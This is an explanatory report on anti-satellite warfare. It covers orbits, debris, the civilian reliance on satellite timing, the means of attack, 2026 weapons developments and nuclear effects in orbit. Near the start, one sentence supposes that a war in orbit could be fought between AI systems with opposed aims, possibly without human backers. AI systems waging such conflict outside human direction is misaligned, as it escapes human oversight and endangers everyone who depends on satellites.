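# Anti-satellite warfare, orbital debris cascades and civilian dependence on satellite timing

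## What is in orbit, and what do people on the ground get from it?

Anti-satellite warfare is the attempt to destroy, blind, jam or hack satellites. An attack can hurt people on the ground by creating debris or radiation that spoils an orbit for everyone who uses it, or by cutting off broadband, weather data and the time signal that phone networks, power grids and financial firms use to set their clocks. In September 2026 the United States disclosed that it has weapons in orbit, and on 1 December the Pentagon confirmed a recent Chinese test of a space-based weapon, as Trevithick and Altman reported in *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (2026). What China tested remains unclear. Anonymous sources told Reuters that it belongs to a system for hitting satellites with a missile or projectile, and that the test left no dangerous debris.

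A war that reached orbit might be between states, or between AI systems with opposed aims, with or without human backers. Estimating what people would lose, and for how long, starts with knowing what is in orbit, what keeps it there and what it does for people on the ground.

### Three regions

Satellites mostly orbit in three regions, each suited to different work. Low Earth orbit (LEO) extends up to about 2,000 km. According to the European Space Agency's *Types of orbits* (2020), satellites generally stay above 180 km because the air below is too thick, and the 2,000 km ceiling reflects the harsh Van Allen radiation belts above it. Geostationary orbit (GEO) is 35,786 km above the equator. A satellite there circles the Earth in the time the Earth takes to turn once, so it stays over one spot and a dish on the ground never has to move. Medium Earth orbit (MEO) lies between LEO and GEO. Most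 navigation satellites fly there at about 20,200 km, where, according to the University of Twente, a satellite completes two orbits for each turn of the Earth.

| Region | Altitude | Speed | Time per orbit | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEO | up to 2,000 km | about 7.8 km/s near the bottom | about 90 minutes near the bottom | broadband, imaging, surveillance |
| MEO (navigation satellites) | about 20,200 km | about 3.9 km/s | about 12 hours | position and time |
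| GEO | 35,786 km | about 3 km/s | 23 hours 56 minutes | television, weather, missile warning |

Three satellites in GEO can cover nearly the whole Earth, but a signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up and come back. That delay does little harm to weather forecasting and television, so the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) matches those uses with GEO. It matches LEO with fast internet and video calls, which the delay would harm. A LEO satellite covers only a small patch of ground and soon moves past it, so operators fly constellations of hundreds or thousands.

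LEO supplies fast broadband, sharp images of the ground for farmers, rescue teams and armies, and some of the world's weather data. GEO supplies television, a continuous watch on the weather and, as Cook notes in *How China's space weapons could threaten America* (2026), early warning of missile launches. These roles overlap, and Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a self-described rough research note, lists weather monitoring and missile detection among the main things the world would lose with LEO. Communication satellites are the most numerous. *Space Sustainability* (2027), a forthcoming chapter from the Swiss university EPFL, finds that over 90% of the 12,812 working satellites in 2025 served communication or navigation. The few that watch the ground map floods and wildfires through smoke and cloud, and their pictures of vegetation in the African Sahel gave early warning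 of drought as far back as the 1980s.

### Why things stay up, and why some come down

An orbiting object is falling. In an explainer, ESA compares it to a ball thrown from a very tall tower. If the ball is thrown hard enough, the ground curves away as fast as the ball drops, so the ball never lands.

In a circular orbit at a distance *r* from the Earth's centre, gravity accelerates an object by GM/*r*², where GM (the gravitational constant times the Earth's mass) is about 398,600 km³/s². Moving in a circle of that radius at speed *v* requires an acceleration of *v*²/*r*. Equating the two accelerations gives *v* = √(GM/*r*), which is 7.6 km/s at an altitude of 550 km, 3.9 km/s for a navigation satellite and 3.1 km/s in GEO. The speed does not depend on the object's mass, so a fleck of paint moves as fast as a space station at the same height.

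A satellite needs almost no fuel to stay in a high orbit. In low orbits, there is still enough air to slow objects slightly. As an object sinks into denser air, the drag increases until the object burns up. Air thins so sharply with height that drag clears the lowest orbits quickly but barely affects anything above 1,000 km. NASA's *Frequently Asked Questions* on debris says that debris stays in orbit for several years below 600 km and for a thousand years or more above 1,000 km.

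Satellites in low Earth orbit (LEO) lose height faster when the Sun is active, because it heats the upper atmosphere and denser layers rise to where the satellites are. NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *Satellite Drag* says that LEO satellites have to boost their orbits about four times a year when the Sun is quiet, and may have to do so every two or three weeks at the peak of its 11-year cycle. Small changes in height matter too. In January 2026 SpaceX announced that it would lower about 4,400 satellites of its Starlink broadband network from 550 km to about 480 km. In *SpaceX lowering orbits of 4,400 Starlink satellites for safety's sake* (2026), Starlink's engineering chief Michael Nicolls explained that this was partly because, with the Sun at its quietest, drag would bring a dead satellite down from the lower orbit in a few months instead of more than four years.

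Collisions in LEO are violent because objects at the same height move at the same speed but in different directions, on orbits that tilt at many angles to the equator and cross. Two objects that each move at speed *v* and meet at an angle θ collide at a relative speed of 2*v* sin(θ/2). At 7.5 km/s each, that is 10.6 km/s for a right-angled crossing and 15 km/s for a head-on one, which fits NASA's figures of 10 km/s on average and up to 15. At 10 km/s, a one-gram fragment carries 50,000 joules, as much as a one-tonne car at 36 km/h, and delivers it to a spot the size of a fingernail.

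Collisions in GEO would be slower than in lower orbits because satellites there all travel eastward above the equator. Even a derelict whose orbit has tilted by 15 degrees would cross the others at a relative speed of about 0.8 km/s, though that is still faster than many bullets.

### How much is up there

ESA (2026) counted about 15,800 working satellites on 2 November 2026, among about 47,360 objects tracked by surveillance networks. Everything in orbit weighs more than 17,500 tonnes in total. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell's *Satellite statistics* (Jonathan's Space Pages, 2026) listed 17,316 working satellites on 26 November, 11,177 of them Starlinks, but only 35,163 catalogued objects.

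The gap in tracked objects probably comes from the catalogues. NASA put the American catalogue at more than 34,000 objects in August 2026, close to McDowell's total, whereas ESA's annual *Space Environment Report* (2026) combines American data with a Russian set. The gap in working satellites is harder to explain. Operators launched over 4,000 satellites in 2025, so three and a half weeks of launches would account for a few hundred of the missing 1,500. The rest presumably depends on whether each source counts satellites that have stopped transmitting as working. For most purposes, the number of working satellites can't be given more exactly than about 16,000 to 17,000.

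By McDowell's count, 94% of working satellites are in LEO. An earlier tally in Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* (2025) listed about 264 in MEO and 571 in GEO. So the world's satellite timing comes from fewer satellites than SpaceX builds for Starlink in a few weeks.

McDowell's figures also show the effect of drag. The lower part of LEO holds 14,770 working satellites and only 32 catalogued pieces of debris. The upper part holds 1,504 working satellites and 9,166 pieces. The big constellations fly low enough for drag to pull debris out of orbit, and most of the trackable debris is in the less-used orbits above them.

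Trackable wreckage is the smaller part of the problem. American radars and telescopes routinely follow objects larger than about 10 cm. Below that size, agencies sample the sky with radar and fill in the rest with statistical models. ESA's model, for February 2026, gives these totals:

| Size | Estimated number | Effect of a hit on a satellite |
|---|---|---|
| over 10 cm | 68,450, including about 11,300 working satellites | breaks it apart |
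| 1 to 10 cm | 1.5 million | most likely disables it |
| 1 mm to 1 cm | 230 million | can end the mission by piercing a tank or another vital part |

If the model is right, at least 20,000 objects larger than 10 cm are missing from the catalogue that ESA cites. The estimate in the bottom row is even less certain. ESA's previous estimate, for August 2024, was 130 million, and NASA estimates that there are about 100 million millimetre-sized pieces. The increase since ESA's previous estimate may be real, or ESA may have revised its model. Either way, the number could be off by a factor of two.

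The smallest class of debris is the most likely to disable a working satellite. Operators can steer a satellite with an engine around objects they can track, but not around lethal non-trackable debris, the fragments too small to follow from the ground but large enough to disable a satellite. NASA ranks millimetre-sized debris as the greatest penetration risk to most robotic missions in low Earth orbit, and Forethought attributes more than 95% of mission-ending collisions to pieces between 1 mm and 1 cm.

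The risk to any one satellite is low for now, which Forethought estimates at between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 per year. It compares orbit to a highway where very fast cars drive in both directions, with no rule about which side to use. Running across once is fairly safe, but a satellite stays on the road for years.

### Position and time from clocks in orbit

A global navigation satellite system (GNSS) is a fleet of satellites that broadcast the time. The four systems are GPS (United States), Galileo (European Union), BeiDou (China) and GLONASS (Russia). Every satellite carries atomic clocks, and its signal contains the time it was sent and the satellite's position at that moment.

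The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get a distance. From a satellite directly overhead, the trip takes about 67 thousandths of a second, according to MSOE's lecture notes *GPS Operation*. Light travels 30 cm in a billionth of a second, so the timing has to be very precise. A receiver clock off by a thousandth of a second would make every distance wrong by 300 km.

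Putting an atomic clock in every phone would solve this, but such clocks are too big and too expensive. The actual solution is neater. The receiver times all the signals against the same cheap clock, so the same error affects every distance, and, as Scientific American explains, the receiver can treat that error as one more unknown. For each satellite *i*, at the known position (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*, *zᵢ*), the measured distance is

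*pᵢ* = √((*x* − *xᵢ*)² + (*y* − *yᵢ*)² + (*z* − *zᵢ*)²) + *c·b*

where *x*, *y* and *z* are the receiver's coordinates, *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the error of its clock. Four unknowns need four equations, hence four satellites. With a wrong value of *b* the four distances do not meet at a single point, and the receiver adjusts *b* until they do.

Solving for *b* also corrects the receiver's clock. Much of industry uses GPS for this correction, which the MSOE notes call a side benefit. According to the US government's page on GPS *Timing*, it gives users the time to within 100 billionths of a second, free of charge, when they would otherwise have to buy and run atomic clocks. A receiver on a mast at a surveyed position needs only one satellite to keep its clock right, because *x*, *y* and *z* are already known.

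Hardly anyone thinks about GPS as a source of precise time. *GPS and Business Efficiency*, another US government page, describes how wireless networks use GPS time to keep their base stations synchronized and share scarce radio spectrum. Power grids and financial networks rely on precise time as well. If the signal vanished, the clocks in these systems would keep running but begin to drift. How long they stay accurate enough, which engineers call holdover, depends on the clock.

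The satellites' own clocks drift too. *Knowing Where We Are*, from the US standards institute NIST, notes that better clocks on the ground regularly correct them. Satellite timing therefore also depends on ground stations.

### Damaged orbits and lost services

Wrecked satellites and failing phone networks have separate causes, and either can happen without the other.

Jamming disrupts satellite services without damaging the satellites or creating debris. A jammer drowns out a satellite's signal with noise, while a spoofer imitates it with a false one. NIST reports that jamming has caused widespread GPS outages around Ukraine and in the Middle East.

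The United States, Russia, China and India have all shot down their own satellites in weapons tests, as Matt Korda and Nivedita Raju recount in the Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026). These tests destroyed no enemy satellites, but McDowell's list still contains 2,650 pieces of debris from anti-satellite weapons, nearly a quarter of all catalogued debris. Even an attack on a satellite in use would not necessarily interrupt a service. Experts told Cook that losing one Starlink satellite would not have a debilitating effect because the constellation has so many others. Losing one of a handful of advanced spy satellites would be more serious.

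The navigation satellites that provide timing are also far above the debris from collisions in LEO. In 2009 the working satellite Iridium 33 hit the dead Cosmos 2251 at a height of 790 km. According to *Space Sustainability*, the debris spread between 200 and 1,700 km, across most of LEO. The navigation satellites fly more than 18,000 km above the top of that cloud. A collision like this can endanger imaging and broadband satellites for decades without disrupting GPS time.

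A nuclear explosion in orbit could do both kinds of harm at once. According to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. The agency says this capability could cause "rapid and sudden loss or degradation of thousands of satellites" (David, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*, 2026). Much of the damage would come from radiation, which ruins electronics without breaking a satellite apart and can linger, harming satellites that were far from the blast.

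## How can satellites be attacked, and who can do it now?

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) places the means of attacking satellites on a scale from reversible to permanent, according to Karabashian's *DIA’s Challenges to Security in Space 2026* (2026), an article for a company that hopes to sell satellites for very low orbits. Jamming, the mildest attack, ends when the attacker switches off the jammer, while a nuclear explosion in orbit, the harshest, adds radiation to space that can take years to fade. An attacker will also weigh whether the debris could hit its own satellites and whether the victim could prove who was responsible.

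| Means | What it does | Reversible? | Debris? | Can the victim tell who did it? | Who has shown it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-ascent missile | Smashes the satellite | No | Yes, often a lot | Yes: radar and warning satellites see the launch | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Co-orbital weapon | Approaches, then grabs, jams, shoots or rams | Depends on the method | Yes, if it shoots or rams | Tracking shows the approach, but not the intent | Soviet Union and Russia; China has towed its own satellite |
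| Laser or microwave | Dazzles or burns sensors; may ruin electronics | Dazzling yes, burning no | Little or none | Often hard: the damage can look like a fault | United States (a 1997 test); Russia and China field ground lasers |
| Jamming and spoofing | Drowns or imitates a signal | Yes | None | Direction-finding locates the transmitter; its owner may deny it | Many states, in current wars |
| Intrusion (hacking) | Disrupts or takes over satellites, control computers or users' equipment | Usually, after repairs | None, unless the intruder causes a collision | Slow and open to dispute | The unknown attackers of Viasat in 2022; Ukraine blamed Russia |
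| Strike on a ground station | Cuts the link for control or data | Yes, by rebuilding or rerouting | None | Yes for a missile, harder for sabotage | Within reach of any state with long-range missiles |
| Nuclear explosion in orbit | Damages satellites in view at once and others over weeks to months | No | Little at first, but dead satellites cannot steer | Probably, if trackers knew the satellite that carried it | United States and Soviet Union, in tests up to 1962 |

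According to Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026), thirteen countries are developing ways to attack satellites, but they have used only non-destructive ones in war. This makes sense because jamming is cheap and doesn't force the other side to retaliate. The foundation relies on open sources, as New Space Economy's *Global Counterspace Capabilities 2026 and the Shift Toward Everyday Space Conflict* (2026) points out, so its survey is bound to miss some secret weapons.

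### Missiles, and why missile defence reaches satellites

A direct-ascent missile can destroy a satellite without an explosive by being in its path at the right moment. A satellite at 550 km moves at 7.6 km/s, so even a stationary object would hit it with 29 million joules per kilogram, about seven times the energy of the same mass of TNT.

Reaching a satellite's altitude is the easy part of attacking it with a missile. If we ignore air resistance and the Earth's curvature, a missile that burns out at speed *v* flies farthest when it leaves at 45 degrees, landing *v*²/*g* away, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. If it goes straight up, it climbs to *v*²/2*g*. As a rule of thumb, then, a missile can reach an altitude of about half its maximum range.

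A missile with a maximum range of *D* can climb to a height of at most *R* sin(*D*/2*R*), where *R* is the Earth's radius. A missile with a range of 1,100 km can reach 550 km, and one with a range of 10,000 km can reach 4,500 km. Even a missile that could hit the far side of the planet would climb only about 6,400 km, less than a third of the way to the navigation satellites. Many countries therefore own rockets that could reach low Earth orbit, but far fewer own rockets that could reach anything above it.

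The hard part is hitting an object a few metres across at that speed, which missile-defence interceptors are designed to do. Interceptors that work above the atmosphere have to find and steer into a small warhead that arrives without notice and may travel among decoys. A satellite is usually larger and its orbit is predictable days ahead, so an interceptor that can hit a warhead can probably hit a satellite at the same height.

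The United States and India have both destroyed satellites with missile-defence interceptors. In February 2008 the US Navy destroyed a failed American spy satellite with an SM-3, a ship-launched interceptor, after modifying the missile's software. India destroyed a satellite in 2019 with an interceptor from its own missile-defence programme. But a country that can hit one satellite on a known path may still be unable to stop a surprise salvo of missiles.

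By American accounts, China has gone furthest in turning a tested anti-satellite weapon into an operational one. It destroyed an old weather satellite in 2007, and that weapon has since become an operational system for targets in LEO, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (July 2026). In 2013 China also sent an object to about 30,000 km and let it fall back. The Space Force sees this as a sign that China may already have a basic weapon against satellites in higher orbits, and the DIA thinks China probably intends to have weapons that can reach GEO.

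Russia tested its Nudol missile on a defunct Soviet satellite in November 2021, and may be working on another missile that a MiG-31 fighter would launch. The Soviet Union flew a modified MiG-31 for the same purpose from 1987, according to *Taking LEO Off the Board* (Stein, 2026), a study of Russian anti-satellite warfare for the Foreign Policy Research Institute.

### Satellites that attack satellites

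The Soviet Union's first working anti-satellite system was a satellite. In the *Istrebitel Sputnik* ("satellite fighter") programme, a ground radar measured the target's orbit and a command station calculated when to launch the attacker. Once in orbit, the attacker used its own radar to approach the target and blew itself up nearby. Stein dates the system's operational service from 1978 to 1993.

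The Soviet Union also put a 23 mm aircraft cannon on a spacecraft in the 1970s, and it is still the only gun known to have been fired in space. In 1987 the Soviet Union launched Polyus, a test platform for an orbital laser. After separating from its rocket, Polyus was supposed to turn 180 degrees and fire its engine to reach orbit. It turned 360 degrees instead, fired its engine in the wrong direction and burned up over the Pacific.

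A modern attacker would have quieter options, and Trevithick and Altman list several: robotic arms that break parts off a satellite or tow it away, sprays that coat its optics and solar panels, jamming at close range, and ramming. Most of these begin with the same manoeuvre as a friendly inspection or repair. In 2022 the Chinese satellite SJ-21 docked with a dead navigation satellite and dragged it to a disposal orbit above GEO. This was responsible disposal, but it also showed that China could do the same to someone else's satellite.

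A satellite's movements are better evidence of its operator's intent than its equipment is. A satellite can approach another without using much fuel only if their orbits lie in nearly the same plane. Tilting an orbit by an angle *i* takes a change in velocity of 2*v* sin(*i*/2), where *v* is the orbital speed. At 7.6 km/s, a 10-degree tilt takes 1.3 km/s, more than many satellites can manage in a lifetime. An operator therefore has to launch into the target's plane or use a lot of fuel to reach it later.

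The U.S. Space Force says Russia launched probable anti-satellite prototypes into low Earth orbit in 2017, 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2025, and that the four most recent went into orbits matching those of American national security satellites. One prototype ejected an object near another Russian satellite, which the Space Force considers a weapons test. In May 2026, Russia used a lot of fuel to move four military satellites, Cosmos 2610 to 2613, close to a Western commercial radar satellite that supplies Ukraine with images.

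By mid-October one of the four, Cosmos 2612, was moving into position beside a US-registered satellite that supports Ukraine (Li, *Could Russia Be Poised to Use an On-Orbit Weapon*, 2026). Washington accused Moscow of doing this deliberately (Livingstone, *‘The West can’t stop me’*, 2026). The satellite belonged to ICEYE US, and analysts told Reuters that the manoeuvre might have been a rehearsal for an attack (The Straits Times, *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say*, 2026). Russia's defence ministry did not answer questions about it.

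None of this proves that Cosmos 2612 carries a weapon, since a spy satellite would also fly close to take pictures or listen in. But if the approach turned into an attack, the target's owner would have very little warning. Some decisions may also be automated. In the Russian defence ministry's journal *Military Thought*, Kovalev and colleagues argue that space combat demands more precision than human pilots can achieve. According to Stein, they expect highly automated or even fully automatic spacecraft, with people able to intervene.

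### Lasers, jammers and hackers

A laser can easily dazzle an imaging satellite because the satellite's telescope gathers the laser light and focuses it on a sensor. A low-power beam blinds the sensor only while it is shining, but a higher-power beam burns the sensor. In 1997, the US Army found that a low-power laser was enough to dazzle the sensor of an American test satellite.

Since 2018 Russia has deployed its Peresvet laser with five divisions of its strategic missile forces, where it can hide the movements of missile launchers from satellites. The U.S. Space Force says China has several ground-based lasers that can disrupt or damage satellite sensors, and expects that more powerful ones could damage the bodies of satellites by the mid-to-late 2020s. *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats* (Deng, 2026) reports that the DIA also says China could put lasers or similar weapons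 into orbit by the end of the decade. Deng's newspaper, the Chinese state-run Global Times, rejects the DIA's account and quotes the military commentator Song Zhongping, who compares the United States to a thief crying "stop thief" and says it exaggerates the threat to justify its own weapons. The United States does have a motive to exaggerate, but that doesn't show that the lasers don't exist.

High-power microwaves would induce currents that disrupt or burn out a satellite's circuits. No state has publicly demonstrated such an attack.

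Jamming is effective because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. A satellite in GEO is about 3,600 times as far from a receiver as a jammer 10 km away, so each watt from the jammer arrives about 13 million times as strong. A dish pointed at the satellite reduces this advantage because it picks up less signal from other directions. This kind of jamming affects only receivers near the jammer. A jammer can also target the satellite's own receiver, which disrupts service for everyone who depends on that channel.

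Chinese military exercises regularly include jammers against satellite communications, radar satellites and GPS. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio spectrum, has called Russian jamming across Europe "extremely worrisome and unacceptable". Britain's Space Command has also accused Russia of persistently jamming British satellites. Secure World Foundation reports that jamming has increased in Iran and that someone has spoofed Starlink signals there.

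Hackers look for the weakest part of a system, which is often on the ground. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, an attacker infected tens of thousands of modems belonging to customers of Viasat, an American company that served Ukraine's government and army. Fortune (2025) reports that the attack cut connections across much of Europe, and that Ukraine blamed Russia. The satellite itself kept working. The operators of about 5,800 German wind turbines lost service and could no longer monitor the turbines remotely.

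Satellites themselves also have weaknesses. According to the foundation's report, some communication satellites in GEO send data without encryption, and attackers could exploit open-source software that satellites use. In the worst case, an intruder could gain control of a satellite's engine and waste its fuel or try to steer it into another object, creating debris if they collide.

Bombing a ground station requires no space technology. A constellation with many stations can send its traffic through another one after an attack, but a system with only a few may lose control of its satellites.

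### What changed in 2026

On 14 September the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, announced that the United States "now has on-orbit space control weapons" that can defend its forces. Asked to say more, he replied that the phrase was "very well thought out" (Smith, *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*, 2026). He did not say whether the weapons work by impact, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Has Space Weapons On Orbit Now, Air Force Secretary Says* (2026).

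Victoria Samson, who co-edits the Secure World Foundation's survey, guessed that they are jammers. She told Smith that Russia and China have jammers in orbit and that she assumes the United States does too. Her guess fits an American pledge not to carry out tests that create debris, though the pledge would not stop the country from owning a weapon that smashes satellites. Samson thought the announcement might backfire, because the United States depends on space the most and would lose the most if fighting broke out there.

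Six weeks later China carried out the test that the Pentagon has since confirmed. Three people familiar with the test told Reuters that China launched a missile from Earth and that a satellite called Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at the missile (*China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, AsiaOne, 5 December 2026). Shiyan-33 is about the size of an SUV and was launched in March, officially to study the space environment.

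Nobody has said publicly whether the projectile hit. The details come from anonymous sources, but radar data from the tracking company LeoLabs lend them some support, since the satellite made several small changes in altitude at about that time.

The reported absence of hazardous debris doesn't show that the projectile missed, because a ballistic missile flies too slowly to stay in orbit and most of its fragments would fall back to Earth within minutes of a hit. China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that it was not aware of the test and that China opposes weapons in space.

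The United States is building a similar weapon. Its Golden Dome programme would put hundreds or thousands of interceptors into orbit to shoot down missiles. The Space Force has committed $3.2 billion to 12 companies for parts of the system and hopes to run a first test in 2028. The Pentagon expects the whole programme to cost about $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

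A rough calculation shows why it needs so many. The best time to hit a missile is while its engine is burning, which lasts only a few minutes. If an interceptor can fly 700 km in that time, it covers a circle of about 1.5 million square kilometres, or about 1/330 of the Earth's surface. Because satellites keep moving, a defender needs at least 330 interceptors spread around the planet to have one within reach of any given launch site, and ten times as many to meet a salvo of ten missiles. Samson made the same point about China, telling Reuters that it had "a long way to go" before it could threaten every launch from Earth.

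Attacking satellites requires far fewer interceptors than missile defense does, because the attacker can wait hours or days for the two orbits to bring an interceptor close to its target. A dozen interceptors could threaten a dozen satellites, even though they would be nearly useless as a missile shield. That makes it hard to build even the first part of a missile shield in orbit without also building an anti-satellite weapon. Two of Reuters' sources said that American officials see China's system this way, and Chinese officials have the same reason to worry about Golden Dome.

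### What a nuclear explosion does in orbit

The weapons described so far attack one satellite or one network at a time, but a nuclear weapon would damage satellites indiscriminately.

A nuclear explosion in space creates no blast wave because there is no air to carry one. Most of its energy leaves as X-rays, which knock electrons out of any satellite they reach. The resulting surge of current can destroy the satellite's electronics. X-rays travel in straight lines, so the Earth shields satellites on its far side from this first effect.

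The slower effect comes from the bomb's radioactive remains. Each atom that splits leaves fragments that emit about six electrons as they decay. A kiloton of fission, a small fraction of the energy of a large warhead, splits about 1.4 × 10²³ atoms and so releases nearly 10²⁴ electrons. Many of them travel at over nine-tenths of the speed of light.

The Earth's magnetic field then traps many of these electrons, in a motion with three parts:

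- A magnetic field bends the path of a moving charge. In low orbit, a typical electron from the bomb circles a field line in a loop a few hundred metres wide while it travels along the line.
- Field lines crowd together toward the poles, where the field is stronger. The stronger field turns the electron back, so it bounces between north and south, about ten times a second.
- The field is weaker farther from the Earth, so the loops are slightly wider on their outer side. This makes the electron drift steadily eastward, and it circles the planet in about an hour.

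Within hours, the explosion surrounds the Earth with a shell of fast electrons. This shell holds particles in the same way as the natural Van Allen belts, but it can be far more intense and reach down to the altitudes where most satellites fly.

A satellite in LEO circles the Earth about 15 times a day, and each pass through the shell of radiation adds to its dose. Charge builds up in the insulating layers of its transistors until they no longer switch properly, and its solar cells lose power. If a satellite is built to withstand five years of natural radiation, a hundredfold rise in the dose rate would use up that protection in 18 days, and a tenfold rise would do so in six months. Most of the satellites would therefore fail over weeks to months rather than all at once.

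The shell eventually empties as electrons strike the thin upper air, change direction and descend deep enough for the atmosphere to absorb them. This happens quickly on field lines that stay low and slowly on higher ones.

The evidence on how nuclear explosions affect satellites comes mainly from Starfish Prime, a test on 9 July 1962 in which the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 km above the Pacific, near Johnston Island. Some of the electrons from the explosion stayed in orbit for about five years. Two American satellites, Transit 4B and TRAAC, lost power and stopped transmitting within about five weeks. At least seven satellites, about a third of those then in low orbit, failed in the following months, including Britain's first, Ariel 1.

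The most informative case is Telstar 1, the communications satellite that relayed the first live television across the Atlantic. It reached orbit the day after the explosion, so the X-rays cannot have hit it, but it still stopped responding to commands in November. Engineers at Bell Labs got it working again in January 1963, partly by cutting power to the damaged transistors to let the built-up charge leak away, but it failed permanently in February.

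Telstar shows that trapped radiation can disable a satellite without the explosion's initial flash. It is less useful for estimating how long a satellite would last today, because its orbit ran through the natural inner belt, Soviet nuclear tests in October and November 1962 added more electrons, and its primitive transistors had no protection against such a dose. Engineers now know how to protect against radiation, but shielding is heavy, and builders of cheap satellites for low orbit have little reason to pay for more protection than natural radiation levels require.

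The height of a nuclear explosion also affects how many satellites it could damage immediately. At an event on CSIS's *Nukes in Space*, a speaker from the Washington think tank said an explosion at 2,000 km would have many more satellites in view than one at 400 km. As a rough geometric estimate, if satellites were spread evenly at 550 km, an explosion at 400 km would have about 13% of them in its line of sight, and one at 2,000 km about 28%. With some 16,000 working satellites in LEO, that comes to around 2,100 and 4,500. These are upper limits on the immediate damage, because X-rays weaken with distance. The X-rays reaching the nearest satellites from an explosion at 2,000 km would be about a hundredth as intense as those from one at 400 km.

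The DIA's warning of a sudden loss or degradation of thousands of satellites therefore looks possible, but at the upper end of the plausible range. Fortune's description of a weapon that would take out virtually every satellite in low orbit "at once" goes too far, because at least two thirds of them would be behind the Earth when it detonated, although they would still be exposed to the electrons afterwards.

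### Russia's reported nuclear satellite

In 2024, American officials publicly accused Russia of developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon and said an unarmed test vehicle was probably already in orbit. They meant Cosmos 2553, which Russia launched in 2022 into an unusual orbit at about 2,000 km. Stein (who gives the number as 2558) thinks the satellite may have tested how well electronics withstand long exposure to high radiation, which a bomb waiting in orbit would have to survive. Stein also thinks the satellite has since failed.

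On 23 November 2026, two German broadcasters and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Western intelligence agencies expect Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S as early as December. The outlets said Russia built the satellite several years ago and has stored it near Moscow, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Dismisses Reports About Alleged Nuclear-Armed Satellite Launch* (2026). According to warnings in November, it could be in orbit within 60 days, or by late January 2027 at the latest.

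Russia denies the accusation. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said the report contained so many "alleged" and "possible" claims that it was hardly worth taking seriously. Russia's embassy in Berlin called it propaganda and said Russian activities in space are peaceful and lawful. When the United States first made its accusation in 2024, President Vladimir Putin said Russia opposed putting nuclear weapons in space, which the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids.

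German officials have neither confirmed nor denied the reports. According to Cook's *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (2026), a government spokesman said only that Berlin takes them "very seriously". In June the head of Germany's Space Command, Major General Michael Traut, had spoken more cautiously of a "suspicion" that Russia may be working on the technology.

The US government states openly that Russia is developing a nuclear-armed satellite, and the Pentagon takes this seriously enough to rehearse for it. In March 2026, US Space Command, allied governments and contractors simulated a Russian nuclear explosion in orbit, according to Defense One's *A Russian space nuke was focus of US wargame, Space Command says* (2026). But the claim that a launch is only weeks away rests on leaks from intelligence agencies, and outsiders cannot check it.

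Stein's study gives a reason why Russia might want the weapon. During the Cold War the United States had only a few important satellites, and the Soviet Union could plan to destroy them individually. That plan wouldn't work against Starlink, because an attacker using one missile per satellite would need thousands, and SpaceX could replace many of the losses.

In *Military Thought*, Toporkov and colleagues argue that Starlink and the commercial imaging networks serve the American military and are therefore legitimate targets. According to Stein's summary, their proposals include blinding satellites with lasers and destroying satellites and ground control centres with precision weapons. They also suggest releasing clouds of material a few kilometres up to block signals temporarily, and placing jamming satellites in the same orbits as Starlink.

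None of those proposals is nuclear, and the link to nuclear weapons is Stein's inference. He argues that only a nuclear weapon could achieve a "mass kill" of a whole constellation, and that Golden Dome gives Russia another reason to want one because Golden Dome's interceptors would threaten the missiles that Russian deterrence depends on. He concludes that in a nuclear war, Russia might decide to "take LEO off the board" for everyone.

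The argument is plausible, but journal articles don't show what Russia has decided to do, and Stein himself says that Moscow reveals little about its plans. An explosion would also do Russia considerable harm. It would damage Russian satellites along with all the others, including those of China, which had about 1,500 satellites and other payloads in orbit by mid-2026 and keeps a crew on its space station. Russian forces in Ukraine have used pictures from a Chinese satellite company.

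Russia made only 17 launches in 2025 and has far fewer satellites to lose than the United States. In a limited war it would have good reasons to stay with jamming, hacking and close approaches. Those reasons would weaken if its leaders believed they were about to lose a nuclear war, or that American interceptors were about to make their missiles useless.

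## How much debris does a destroyed satellite leave, and how long does it stay?

In January 2007 China destroyed a weather satellite weighing less than a tonne, and nearly 2,500 trackable pieces of it were still in orbit 18 years later. In February 2008 the United States destroyed a satellite more than twice as heavy, and the last catalogued piece burned up within two years. The main difference was height, about 865 km for the Chinese satellite and 249 km for the American one.

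### What happens in the impact

In an ordinary crash, the force spreads through a metal structure at roughly the speed of sound in the metal, about 6 km/s in aluminium, which gives the structure time to bend. An object arriving at 10 km/s is moving faster than that, so the metal in front of it cannot move aside, and a shock wave squeezes the metal to more than 150 billion pascals, several hundred times the pressure that aircraft aluminium can withstand. Under that pressure both objects flow almost like liquids. When the shock reaches a far surface, it reflects and tears pieces off.

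A very small object only makes a hole in a satellite. For example, a piece of debris 1.6 mm wide hit a space shuttle at about 9 km/s and left a 6 mm hole through a radiator (Sharma and Baskar, 2025, *Space Environment and Debris*). A larger object shatters on the satellite's outer wall, and fragments of both spray the inside.

To separate damage from complete break-up, engineers divide the energy of the impact by the mass of the target:

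*ε* = *mv*²/(2*M*)

Here *m* is the mass of the smaller object, *v* is the relative speed of the two objects, and *M* is the mass of the satellite. Researchers usually assume that the whole satellite breaks up if *ε* is at least 40 joules per gram, which is only enough energy to warm aluminium by about 45°C. At 10 km/s, an object with 1/1,250 of the satellite's mass reaches this threshold, so a fragment of about 700 grams could have shattered the Chinese weather satellite Fengyun-1C.

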